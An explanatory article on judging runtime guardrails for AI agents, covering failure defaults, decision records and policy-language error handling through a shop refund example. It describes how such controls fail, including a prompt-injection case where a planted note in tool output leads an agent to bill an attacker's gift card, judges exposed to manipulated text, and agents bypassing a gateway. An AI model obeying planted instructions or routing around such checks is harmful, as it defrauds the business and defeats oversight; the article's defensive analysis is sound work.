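# How to judge runtime guardrails for AI agents: failure defaults, decision records, simulation, policy versions and speed

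## What a runtime guardrail is and what it is judged on

A runtime guardrail is software outside an AI agent's model that checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and allows, blocks, changes or holds it. An agent here means a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. The model picks the steps as it goes, and the same request can lead to different steps on different runs. Instructions in the prompt make a bad step less likely, but Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt cannot stop a step once the model proposes it. A guardrail can, because the model only produces text and another program has to run the tool. The guardrail checks the action before that program runs it.

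Companies now sell such layers. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's cloud division AWS announced a policy engine that sits on the gateway between agents and their tools.

One example runs through everything that follows. An online shop lets an agent handle customer service, and one of the agent's tools pays refunds. The shop has three rules:

1. The agent may refund up to 200 euros to the customer who owns the order.
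2. A refund to the owner of more than 200 and up to 1,000 euros needs a person's approval first.
3. An order with a fraud flag gets no refund at all.

Even a policy this short needs conventions for handling conflicts and gaps. A 150-euro refund on a flagged order satisfies rule 1 but breaks rule 3, so the shop has to decide which rule takes precedence. A 1,200-euro refund matches none of the three rules, so the outcome depends on what the guardrail does when no rule applies.

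### One refund, from proposal to effect

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund 150 euros. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The sample call in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* names a refund tool and gives an order number, an amount of 450 and the reason "Defective product". Before any money moves, the call stops at the enforcement point, where it waits for a verdict. In AWS's product, the enforcement point is the gateway.

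The rule engine, the component that evaluates the policy, now needs facts that the call doesn't contain, such as who owns the order and whether it carries a fraud flag. These facts can't come from the model, since it may have just read a message from somebody who wants the money. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a research guardrail that takes them from a snapshot of the shop's own database and treats the call as untrusted data. In its worked example, an attacker has planted a note in a tool's output claiming that the customer already approved an exchange. Without the guardrail, the agent acts on the note and bills the price difference to the attacker's gift card. With it, the engine finds no confirmation on file and no such card on the account, so it denies the call.

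The ownership check is worth including. Sankar and colleagues ran five small and mid-sized models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and their guardrail stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which would have acted on something that did not belong to the customer.

The amount also comes from the model, but checking it is sound because the amount in the call is the amount the tool will pay. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between a customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, and an order quantity, which comes from the model and which the policy restricts to permitted values.

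With call and facts in hand, the engine evaluates the policy. LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit covers a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks outright. The engine combines them like this:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no rule ended in an error)

The shop's policy fits the scheme if the permit rule allows refunds to the owner of up to 1,000 euros, the requirement rule allows refunds above 200 euros only with an approval on file, and the forbid rule blocks refunds when the fraud flag is set.

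| Proposed refund to the owner | Permit | Requirement | Forbid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 euros, no flag | holds | does not apply | does not apply | allow |
| 600 euros, no flag, no approval | holds | fails | does not apply | deny, or ask for approval |
| 150 euros, fraud flag | holds | does not apply | applies | deny |
| 1,200 euros, no flag | none holds | fails without an approval | does not apply | deny |

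Cedar, the policy language in AWS's product, has only permit and forbid rules. A forbid overrides a permit, and a call that no permit covers is denied. It is easy to make a small mistake when turning a written requirement into such a rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but its code tests for an amount below 500, which wrongly excludes a refund of exactly $500.

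The engine's answer is called the verdict. LeanGuard and Cedar have two verdicts, allow and deny. *Agentao* (2026) has a third outcome that asks a person, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) includes rewriting the action among a guardrail's options. In *Kairos* (2026), the monitor holds some outgoing requests at the boundary while the agent keeps working, and releases or refuses them later. An engine with two verdicts can still handle the shop's second rule. It denies the 600-euro refund, the agent asks for approval, and the engine allows the repeated call because the approval is now among the facts. LeanGuard ties each customer confirmation to one exact proposal and accepts it only once, so confirming one transaction doesn't approve the next.

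The enforcement point then carries out the verdict. If the call is allowed, LeanGuard writes a reservation before the tool runs, which keeps the agent from repeating a one-time payment while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. A denied call returns an error to the agent, usually with a reason. Either way, the guardrail should store a decision record with the request, the facts it used, the policy version (the exact state of the rules at that moment), the rule that decided, and the verdict.

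### Rule engines and model judges

The engine in this walk-through is deterministic, meaning that the same call, facts and policy version always give the same verdict. The facts include the current time. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, so an identical call can pass on day 89 and fail on day 91.

Other guardrails use a model, either a classifier that scores the call or a language model that reads it and writes a verdict. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system. When a prepared profile does not cover a request, a language model rules on it by weighing whether the task needs it and whether it is safe. Using a model is attractive because nobody can write a rule for every case, and comparing database fields cannot establish whether the story about the kettle is believable.

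*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared the approaches by running one policy over the same structured facts as logic rules, as hand-written checking code, and as a prompt to an open-source reasoning model. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. When the prompt kept the facts but left out the explicit rules, the model got only 15 right, blocking four permitted actions and allowing one forbidden action. I would not read much into the perfect scores, since there were few scenarios and Ravindran and Deochake designed them together with the rules. The drop is more interesting because it suggests that the model did well mainly when the prompt spelled out the policy.

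The choice between a rule engine and a language model first affects how well a verdict can be explained. When a rule engine refuses a refund, the reason is the rule that failed, and anyone with the stored inputs can rerun the check. A language model can also write a reason, but that reason may not reflect what produced the verdict, and a second run may give a different verdict. Kaptein and colleagues require deterministic rules because an auditor could not otherwise reproduce a decision from the log. *AgentBouncer* reduces the problem with a cache that returns the earlier verdict when a request repeats, but only within the same run.

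A rule engine that passes a test will keep handling that case the same way until somebody edits the policy, and analysis tools can cover all cases at once. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, which its analyser proves can never allow anything. A passed test of a model judge is closer to one sample of its behaviour. In ToolGuardian, the solver for the logic rules added negligible time compared with the model, which read 2,748 tokens and wrote 586 for an average runtime verdict.

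A judge model also creates a security problem because it has to read the action it judges. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that the judge is therefore still exposed to the data, even though it is separate from the agent. An attacker who can influence the text of a refund request can try to manipulate both the agent and the judge.

Many designs combine a model with fixed rules. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy once per task, before the agent starts, and an enforcer checks every tool call against it. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a Cedar rule compares the score with a threshold. The model may score the same input differently on different runs, so the decision may change even though the comparison is repeatable.

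A rule engine can still make the wrong decision. Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". For example, the engine will refuse the $500 refund every time, even if refusing it is a mistake.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The shop's rules check each call separately, so the agent could pay the same customer 200 euros five times. Each payment would satisfy rule 1, and the shop would pay out 1,000 euros without anyone's approval.

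Kaptein and colleagues built their framework around cases like this. What they check is the path, meaning the sequence of steps the agent has taken on a task so far. Each rule *j* is a function

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P_i the path up to step *i*, s\* the proposed next step, and Σ a set of facts shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has opened which confidential data. The output is the probability that the step breaks the rule. The engine combines the rules into one score, v_i = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j). For yes-or-no rules like the shop's, the score jumps to 1 as soon as one rule fails. Graded rules behave less comfortably: ten of them at 0.1 each already give 0.65, so the total can block a step to which no single rule objects. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem, and they concede that the scores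 in their reference implementation measure severity and are not calibrated probabilities.

The engine checks rules in two phases. At registration it applies every rule that depends on the agent alone. These rules check whether the agent has a documented purpose and an owner, and whether its definition still matches the fingerprint taken when the organisation registered it. An agent that fails never starts. The engine applies the remaining rules at each step. To avoid rereading the whole path, it keeps a small state, for instance the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved, and how many steps have passed. The refund agent would need little more than a running total per customer, and updating a total takes the same time however long the task gets. Kaptein and Khan expect modest overhead, but they support this only with argument, as their paper reports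 no experiments. Both are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such an engine.

AWS has a version in production. Its Dogwood language adds conditions on past events to Cedar, and AWS's *Temporal policies* shows a rule that permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. The shop's second rule is the same, with euros in place of shares. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three drawbacks: the engine must keep an event history, checks can slow down as the history grows, and Cedar's formal analysis no longer works on policies with such conditions.

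The order of events can also affect whether a limit holds. Suppose a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once. A rule that sums completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that sums requests denies the third. AWS's history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a cap on refunds resets in each new session. A shop that wants a limit per customer would do better to keep the total in its own database and pass it to the engine as a fact.

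Violations of this kind are common, at least among the models that Sankar and colleagues tested. Of their 1,702 stopped calls, 411 came before a required step, usually authenticating the customer or reading the record. Of those 411, 164 were caught only by two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

### Two principles from the 1970s

The basic design is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, other programs or devices against what its user may access. He required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

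Agent guardrails meet these conditions unevenly. *Kairos* observes that tool-call monitors can check only the actions an agent declares. If the refund agent can run its own code and that code can reach the payment service, it can pay without going through the gateway. Tamper-proofing means that the agent cannot edit the policy, the facts or the approvals, and *Agenra* (2026) requires this in its design. The size condition counts against using a large language model as judge, and a rule-based guardrail does not automatically meet it either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measures its own tool-call monitor against Anderson's conditions. It concedes that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that the part small enough to verify is a text matcher an adversary can bypass.

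Even a monitor that met all three conditions could allow a payment to the wrong person. In *Agenra*'s example, a compromised directory returns a false address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. The paper also notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that isn't in the policy.

The second principle, fail-safe defaults, settles the case of the 1,200-euro refund. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) credits it to E. Glaser in 1965 and argues that access should be denied unless something explicitly permits it, because people notice a mistaken refusal more readily than mistaken access. If the shop lists what the agent may do and leaves out a legitimate kind of refund, the guardrail refuses it and a customer soon complains. If the shop lists only what the agent may not do, a forgotten case lets the money go out, and nobody has a reason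 to check during normal business.

That default covers a working engine that finds no matching rule. An engine that crashes or times out needs a separate default, either fail-open, where the refund proceeds, or fail-closed, where it doesn't. The shop faces the same choice when a single rule breaks or the fraud flag is missing. Each decision record should let an outsider work out why a refund went through and check that nobody has altered the record since. Before releasing a policy, the shop should be able to test it, prove some of its properties, and try new rules on recorded calls and live traffic without enforcing them. Every policy version needs a signature, a controlled release and a way to withdraw it. Checks must be fast enough that customers don't wait, even for the slowest one in a hundred. The verdicts must also be right, so the shop has to count wrongful blocks as well as missed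 violations and monitor whether the agent still gets its work done. Published requirements, including the AARM specification, cover some of these tests, but a buyer still has to combine the tests into one judgement.

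## What happens when the rule engine cannot answer

Suppose the agent proposes the 150-euro refund for the broken kettle, and the enforcement point holds the call but gets no verdict from the rule engine. If the enforcement point fails open, the shop pays the refund without a check. If it fails closed, a customer with a valid claim gets no refund because the shop's software is down.

Several failures can put the shop in this position:

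- The rule engine has crashed or never started.
- The engine is running but does not answer before the deadline.
- The connection between the enforcement point and the engine drops.
- A reply arrives, but the enforcement point cannot read a verdict in it.
- The verdict is to ask a person, and the person does not respond.
- The engine allows the refund, but the store for decision records cannot write.

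An approval request can go unanswered for days while all the software works as designed. If the record store fails, the verdict still exists and only the proof of it is missing. An engine can also fail on a single rule but keep running, in which case it can still report the error.

The enforcement point has five possible responses.

| Response | What happens to the 150-euro refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
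| Fail-open | The shop pays it unchecked | A flagged order gets a refund |
| Fail-closed | The enforcement point refuses it and returns an error | Valid claims fail until the engine is back |
| Last known policy | The enforcement point checks it against a stored copy of the rules | The copy, or the facts it needs, may be out of date |
| Read-only operation | The agent can look up the order but cannot pay | Lookups run unchecked and may expose customer data |
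| Hold for a person | The refund waits for an employee | The queue grows faster than the staff can clear it |

Falling back on a stored copy of the last known policy helps only if the enforcement point can still read the shop's database. A check needs current data as well as rules. The shop's three rules may stay the same for months, but its fraud flags change by the hour.

### Where the default is set

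The policy cannot determine what happens in an outage because the component that reads it has failed, so the default has to be set in the enforcement point.

In access control, this default is called bias. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing and enforcing access policies, a deny-biased enforcement point lets a request through only if the engine returns Permit, and a permit-biased one stops a request only if the engine returns Deny. The two behave differently when the engine returns neither. A related OASIS draft lists four possible results: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. No rule covers the 1,200-euro refund, so the result is NotApplicable, and a permit-biased gateway would pay it. A crashed engine returns none of the four, so the enforcement point should treat a missing response like Indeterminate.

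Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, lets administrators register outside checks, called admission webhooks, that accept or reject changes to the system. If a webhook does not answer, the `failurePolicy` setting determines the outcome. `Fail`, the default, rejects the change, and `Ignore` lets it through.

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, are less consistent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined how six of them handle approvals, cancellations and timeouts. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model and logged when each action took effect. The frameworks handled timeouts differently. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow its timeout to be set on a tool it could not interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool has finished and taken effect. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and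 Microsoft Agent Framework have no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from outside. The caller received a timeout error, but the action still took effect afterwards.

These deadlines apply to the tool, not the rule engine, but they still matter for the shop. An agent can get a timeout error for a refund while the payment is still going through. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice.

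### Approvals that nobody answers

Holding a refund for a person's approval works only if the refund can't go through in the meantime. Khan built workflows in which one branch asks for approval while a parallel branch carries out an action. In five of the six frameworks, the request paused only its own branch, and the parallel action finished before the person could reject it. The sixth, CrewAI, has no equivalent hold to test because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

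With real models and tasks chosen to provoke the problem, this occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. The action took effect during the pause whenever a model proposed the actions together, so the rate depended on how often models did that. The pattern was much rarer on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. None of the 71 batches with a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, although 9 of GPT-4o's 52 contained two consequential actions. A shop might therefore run for a long time without seeing the fault, then see it as soon as a customer's request calls for two payments at once. Newer models may also batch their calls differently.

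Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each consequential action before the tool performs it. If an action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. It holds only that action, so the agent can still read the order while the refund waits. When Khan routed the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, no consequential action took place before SoundGate released it.

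SoundGate sets no limit on how long an action can wait, so Khan added a small watchdog program that sends a rejection when a deadline expires. In a test with a half-second deadline, the gate refused an action when the deadline expired, again when the agent resubmitted it, and a third time when a valid approval arrived late. A second action, which received its approval in time, went through. If the watchdog itself crashes, the action stays on hold, so the failure causes a delay but no money moves.

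The shop could allow two working days for someone to approve or reject a 600-euro refund. If nobody responds by then, the gate has to reject it, because approving it by default would mean that rule 2 only delays large refunds. In SoundGate, a rejection is permanent for that request, so a later attempt needs a new identifier or the gate will keep rejecting a customer's genuine claim. SoundGate also loses undecided holds when it restarts. No money is paid out as a result, but the agent has to submit the refund again or nobody will be asked about it.

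### Fail-closed operation under injected faults

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately broke an agent's tool calls and counted what reached the target system. (A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.) In the 24 constructed cases, an agent adds an alert to a list, creates or updates a support ticket, or moves a case from one state to the next. Two language models answered each case twice. Xu recorded the 96 responses and replayed them, so no model ran during the tests. A Windows machine and a Linux machine each ran 7,513 trials, including 4,000 without any fault.

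The ten kinds of fault cover the whole life of a call. Before the tool runs, the authorization can be invalid or out of date, or the runtime (the program that executes the agent's calls) can crash right after it reserves the action or just before the action takes effect. After the tool runs, the response can get lost or arrive late, the runtime can crash before it records the result, the evidence can fail to reach the disk, or the closing ledger entry can fail. The other three are a pause or hard stop, a repeated delivery of the same call, and tampering with the stored evidence.

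Xu compared four configurations. The counts below were identical on both machines.

| Configuration | Unauthorized effects | Repeated effects after a crash or replay | Actions per second, Windows | Actions per second, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 100 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 20.57 | 318.81 |
| Fail-closed, nothing stored | 0 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 21.50 | 319.16 |
| Fail-closed, stored authorization and ordinary log | 0 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 11.65 | 163.21 |
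| Full runtime | 0 of 100 | 0 of 200 | 3.00 | 41.94 |

The difference in unauthorized effects follows almost by definition, because a fail-open configuration is one that ignores failed checks. The experiment also injected invalid or stale authorizations, which a working engine can recognise, rather than taking the engine down. The throughput figures are more informative. Refusing unauthorized actions did not measurably reduce throughput, and none of the four configurations blocked a permitted action in 1,000 fault-free trials each.

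Both simple fail-closed configurations repeated actions exactly as often as the fail-open one. Suppose the payment service pays the 150 euros and the runtime crashes before recording the result. After the restart, the refund looks unfinished and its authorization is still valid, so the runtime sends it again. In a follow-up with lost and delayed responses, all three configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. Every repeat was an alert or a ticket update. No change to a case's state was repeated, because the target checks the current state first. A payment service that checks whether an order has already been refunded would protect the shop in the same way.

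The full runtime adds a ledger of reserved and completed actions, a stable identifier that the target recognises, sealed evidence, and reconciliation, which queries the target after a crash to establish what happened. Xu also tested the runtime with parts removed. Without reconciliation, it still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the effect had occurred after any of the 100 crashes that followed an effect. Without the ledger and the functions tied to it, all 170 effects in the comparison lacked a closing record, and the runtime recovered from 200 of 300 faults instead of all 300. The runtime detected all 89 changes to the stored evidence with the seals and none without them.

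In Xu's implementation, the full runtime with these protections had about one-seventh of the fail-open throughput and stored roughly 10 kilobytes more per action. On Windows, where the output went to an external USB drive, median latency was 91 milliseconds higher. That delay could be acceptable for a refund agent, since customers already wait several seconds for its replies. The configuration with stored authorization and an ordinary log is harder to justify, because it halved throughput and did no better than the lower-overhead fail-closed configuration in any of nine comparisons.

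The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review. Xu built all the configurations and the target system, and did not release the code or data with the paper. The trials reuse a small number of cases, only six in the authorization comparison, so 100 out of 100 is weaker evidence than 100 different cases would give. The second machine replayed the same inputs. Each fault occurred within one host, so the trials did not test a broken network between the gateway and the engine.

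Khan tested what happens when SoundGate is unavailable. A wrapper around each tool performs the action only after the gate replies with a release. When the gate had never started, the wrapper did not run the tool. When Khan killed the gate mid-session, the wrapper refused the next action. After restarting from its log, the gate released new work but still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

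Khan also sent the running gate 180,000 malformed inputs, including random bytes, invalid text, messages with missing or wrong fields, forged approvals, half-finished lines, and commands in an impossible order, such as an approval after a cancellation. None caused a release, and the gate kept running. This is good evidence that the gate handles malformed requests safely, but the failure described earlier is a malformed reply from the gate. To guard against those, Khan relies on a fixed list of valid replies and concedes that a bug that corrupts the verdict field could go unnoticed. Khan, an independent researcher, wrote both the gate and its tests.

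A guardrail also gives no verdict on a call that never reaches it. If a developer adds a refund tool and forgets the wrapper, it will issue refunds unchecked, without reporting a fault. To prevent this, Khan ran tools in an environment where the operating system lets them connect only to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails closed, with a connection error the first time anybody uses it, instead of silently failing open. This covers network actions, such as payments, but actions through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

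### When the record cannot be written

A failed record store is hard to handle because the failure may come after the money has moved. Xu's full runtime saves its evidence after the tool has run and does not mark an action complete without it. Xu made the evidence writes fail at four different points in the writing process, and 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. At three of those points, every trial ended with the action unresolved. Elsewhere in the data, 25 trials had an action that took effect exactly once while the runtime still recorded it as unfinished.

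For a refund, being strict about evidence at that stage protects nothing, because the customer already has the money and the ledger shows an open item that somebody has to clear up. SoundGate writes its verdict earlier. In its durable mode, it forces the verdict to disk before it sends the release, so a failed disk write should stop the refund before the payment. If a crash damages the last entry in the log, the gate skips that entry on restart, since no tool can have acted on it. If it finds damage further back, it won't start until an operator repairs the log.

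The shop needs a record before and after each refund attempt, because the outcome can't be known in advance. If the first write fails, the enforcement point should refuse the refund. If the second fails, it should mark the outcome as unknown, check with the payment service, and block retries until the outcome is known.

Writing the decision record before the action can be faster than Xu's figures suggest. SoundGate combines up to 512 entries in one disk write, and Khan measured about 12,000 decisions saved to disk per second. The comparison is rough because Xu's runtime also seals evidence and carries out the action.

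### The case for failing open

The best argument for failing open comes from a Google Cloud outage on June 12, 2025. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes Service Control, a component that checks whether each API request is authorized and within policy and quota. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a new kind of quota check to it. The new code was faulty, but it never ran during the region-by-region rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it.

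That change, made at about 10:45 Pacific time, left some fields blank by mistake. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. In one large region, the restarting servers overloaded a shared database by hitting it at once, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Ventrata reported trouble with its web checkout and payment processing. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled its status page.

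One faulty policy stopped legitimate requests worldwide, most of which had nothing to do with the new check. Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when a check breaks. If a company puts all its agents behind one fail-closed engine, one bad policy could likewise stop refunds, order lookups and customer emails at the same time.

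This argument is strong for quota checks, because if one breaks, some customers exceed their quotas for an hour and Google can correct that later. It does not apply to a check on who may read a customer's files, because an hour of unchecked access can do permanent damage. Google does not state this difference in its promise, although Service Control performs both kinds of check.

Google also announced fixes that would help a fail-closed system just as much. It will spread policy data gradually, keep new code switched off until somebody enables it, and make restarting servers wait for random intervals. The shop needs random waits too, so that when its engine comes back after two hours, the waiting refunds don't all arrive in the same second.

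### A default for each action

The choice becomes easier if the shop makes it separately for each action. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions of one type that the policy would forbid, *L* the loss when a forbidden one goes through, and *D* the cost of delaying a permitted one. Failing open is cheaper on average if

p × L < (1 − p) × D

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. If 2% of proposed small refunds are forbidden and each of those costs the shop 150 euros, failing open costs an average of 3 euros per proposed refund. If delaying a permitted refund by two hours costs 50 cents in goodwill and staff time, failing closed costs an average of 49 cents, so small refunds should fail closed. For standard emails about delivery dates, 0.1% might be forbidden, at 5 euros each, and delaying a permitted email might cost 20 cents. Failing open then costs half a cent per email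 and failing closed about 20 cents, so these emails should fail open.

The least reliable number in the calculation is *p*, because the shop measures it in normal operation, when people know that forbidden refunds fail. Somebody who notices that the checks are off, or who can overload the engine to switch them off, will send as many forbidden refunds as possible. Failing open also removes the 200-euro limit, which is one of the unchecked rules. At 60 refunds an hour, an outage as long as Google's worst would let 160 unchecked refunds through, each for any amount the payment service accepts. For payments that the shop cannot reverse, the worst case should therefore count for more than the average.

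| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a two-hour delay | Default without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No, if the data reaches the wrong person | The conversation stops | Proceed only if the login already limits the agent to this customer's orders |
| Send a standard delivery email | No, but little can go wrong | An annoyed customer | Fail-open |
| Refund up to 200 euros | Only by asking for the money back | Small | Fail-closed, then retry when the engine is back |
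| Refund of more than 200 and up to 1,000 euros | Only by asking for the money back | Small, since approval takes time anyway | Hold for a person |
| Stop a parcel after a fraud report | Yes, by sending it later | The parcel is gone | Fail-open |

Acting can be the cautious choice, as it is with the parcel. If the enforcement point refuses the call to stop the parcel, the shop loses the goods, whereas a parcel stopped by mistake arrives a few days late. For refunds held for a person, the employee has to look up the owner and the fraud flag by hand, because the engine that normally checks them is down.

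This table must be stored in the enforcement point, since the engine cannot supply it during an outage. The enforcement point can look up the tool's name and the amount, which are both in the call, and any tool missing from the table should fail closed. The right timeout depends on how fast the engine normally responds. A shop that wants to comply with the AARM specification has fewer options, because AARM bans fail-open modes.

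### Testing the default

The way to find out what a guardrail does without its engine is to cut the engine off and count the refunds at the payment service. The shop should do this on a test copy of its system, with a test account at the payment provider, and cover each failure:

1. With everything working, send one permitted and one forbidden refund. Exactly one payment should appear. Without this step, a test account that never pays anything would look like perfect fail-closed behaviour.
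2. Stop the engine before the agent starts, and send both refunds again.
3. Kill the engine while a call is waiting for its verdict.
4. Delay the reply until after the deadline and then deliver it. A late "allow" must not release a refund that the enforcement point has already refused.
5. Replace the reply with an empty message, with random text, and with a valid verdict for a different call.
6. Leave an approval unanswered until it expires, then approve it.
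7. Fill the disk on which the decision records are stored.
8. Restart everything, send the same calls again, and count once more.

After each step, the tester should wait longer than the slowest tool can take, because some actions in Khan's tests took effect after the caller had received a timeout. The payment service should then show no payment for a refused refund and exactly one for a refund that succeeds after a retry.

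The guardrail's own log cannot replace a count of real effects kept by the target system. When Xu's trials included a crash right after the effect, the three simpler configurations left a real effect without a closing record every time. Xu could see this only because the target system kept its own count in a separate database. Khan had a tool send a real web request while an approval was pending. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, so someone reading only the approval history would have concluded that the action never happened.

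One clean run is weak evidence that rare timing faults are absent. If *n* independent trials produce no unchecked payment, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A hundred clean trials therefore only bound the failure rate at about 3%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The trials also have to differ in order, amount and the moment of the cut, because repeating one refund 3,000 times mostly tests that refund.

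## What happens when one rule fails or a fact is missing

A rule engine can run normally, answer in time and still allow an action that the policy forbids. Suppose a customer wants 150 euros back on an order that carries a fraud flag, but the database table with the fraud flags isn't responding. The guardrail collects the other facts and sends the request to the engine without the flag. The shop has written its policy in Cedar. One rule permits refunds of up to 200 euros to the owner, and another covers flagged orders:

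```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.fraudFlag == true };
```

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates each rule to true, false or error. Here the permit is true, and the forbid ends in an error because the field it reads does not exist. The engine first checks for a true forbid and finds none. It then finds a true permit and returns Allow, so the shop pays 150 euros on a flagged order.

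The engine's response lists the failed rule next to the verdict, but an enforcement point that reads only the verdict can't distinguish this payment from an ordinary one. The shop's default for outages doesn't apply, because the engine did respond.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a similar case. The policy lets everyone connect to every endpoint, but blocks the admin endpoint unless a field shows that the connection came through the admin network. For all other connections, the program that builds the requests leaves the field out instead of setting it to false, so the blocking rule fails on exactly the connections it should stop.

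### Cedar, Rego and XACML compared

Rego, the language of the general-purpose rule engine Open Policy Agent, treats a missing field as undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, any expression that refers to an undefined value is also undefined, even a comparison with `!=`. A rule that contains such an expression produces no result. The keyword `not` is the exception, because it succeeds when the expression after it is undefined. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* opens with a rule that allows a request if `not input.user.external`. That rule also allows a request that has no information about the user.

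The shop could express "this order has no fraud flag" in three ways:

- `not input.fraud_flag`
- `input.fraud_flag != true`
- `input.fraud_flag == false`

The three give the same result when the flag is true or false. When the flag is missing, the first succeeds and the other two are undefined, so only the first lets the refund through.

A separate deny rule can also fail because a fact that has no bearing on the decision is missing. In one of Open Policy Agent's examples, a deny rule checks a user's location and uses `sprintf` to put the user's name into the error message. If the name is missing, the whole rule produces nothing, so the denial is lost. A newer way of inserting values into text prints "<undefined>" instead and keeps the denial. If the shop's fraud rule used `sprintf` to put the customer's name in its message, a flagged refund could be paid when the customer's record has no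 name.

XACML, an OASIS standard, covers this situation by letting a condition be Indeterminate as well as true or false. A combining algorithm then merges the results of all rules into one decision. The algorithm closest to the shop's policy, deny-overrides, returns Deny if any rule denies the request. If none does but a rule that could have denied it is Indeterminate, the decision is Indeterminate, even if another rule permits the request.

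The table compares the three languages. Rego has no built-in permits and forbids, so it has two columns, one for a policy that uses `not input.fraud_flag` and one for a policy that uses `input.fraud_flag == false`. Both Rego policies return false when no allow rule succeeds. In the table, "Error" includes undefined results.

| Permit rule | Forbid rule | Cedar | Rego with `not` | Rego with `== false` | XACML, deny-overrides |
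|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | does not apply | allow | allow | allow | Permit |
| holds | applies | deny | deny | deny | Deny |
| holds | error | allow | allow | deny | Indeterminate |
| error | does not apply | deny | deny | deny | Indeterminate |
| error | applies | deny | deny | deny | Deny |
| error | error | deny | deny | deny | Indeterminate |

In the third row, Cedar and the first Rego policy allow the flagged refund. XACML leaves the decision to the enforcement point, so a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the refund and a permit-biased one allows it. XACML detects the missing flag only if the rule marks it as an attribute that must be present. Otherwise, the engine supplies an empty list, and checking that list for "true" returns false.

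The choice of algorithm matters as much as the choice of language. The standard lists twelve, including variants that preserve order or match older versions. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit as soon as one rule permits, although its name suggests caution. With the shop's rules side by side, it would pay the flagged refund even when the flag is available. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that the standard's English prose invites such misreadings, and restate the algorithms formally.

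### Why Cedar skips a failed rule

Cedar skips any rule that ends in an error. Its designers considered denying every request for which a rule fails this way. According to Cedar's documentation, they rejected this because an application that works with 100 rules might suddenly deny all requests when the 101st has an error. An application can still read the reported errors and decide differently. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors, but skipping is the only one they implemented.

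The Google outage in the previous section shows that the concern is realistic. But skipping a failed rule has very different effects depending on whether the rule allows or denies requests. Olivier (2026) makes this objection for Cerbos, another rule engine, in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*. If the engine skips a rule that would have allowed a request, it denies the request by default, but if it skips a rule that would have denied the request, it may let the request through.

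Cedar's documentation describes forbid rules as guardrails that permit rules cannot cross. With skipping, a permit crosses one whenever the forbid fails.

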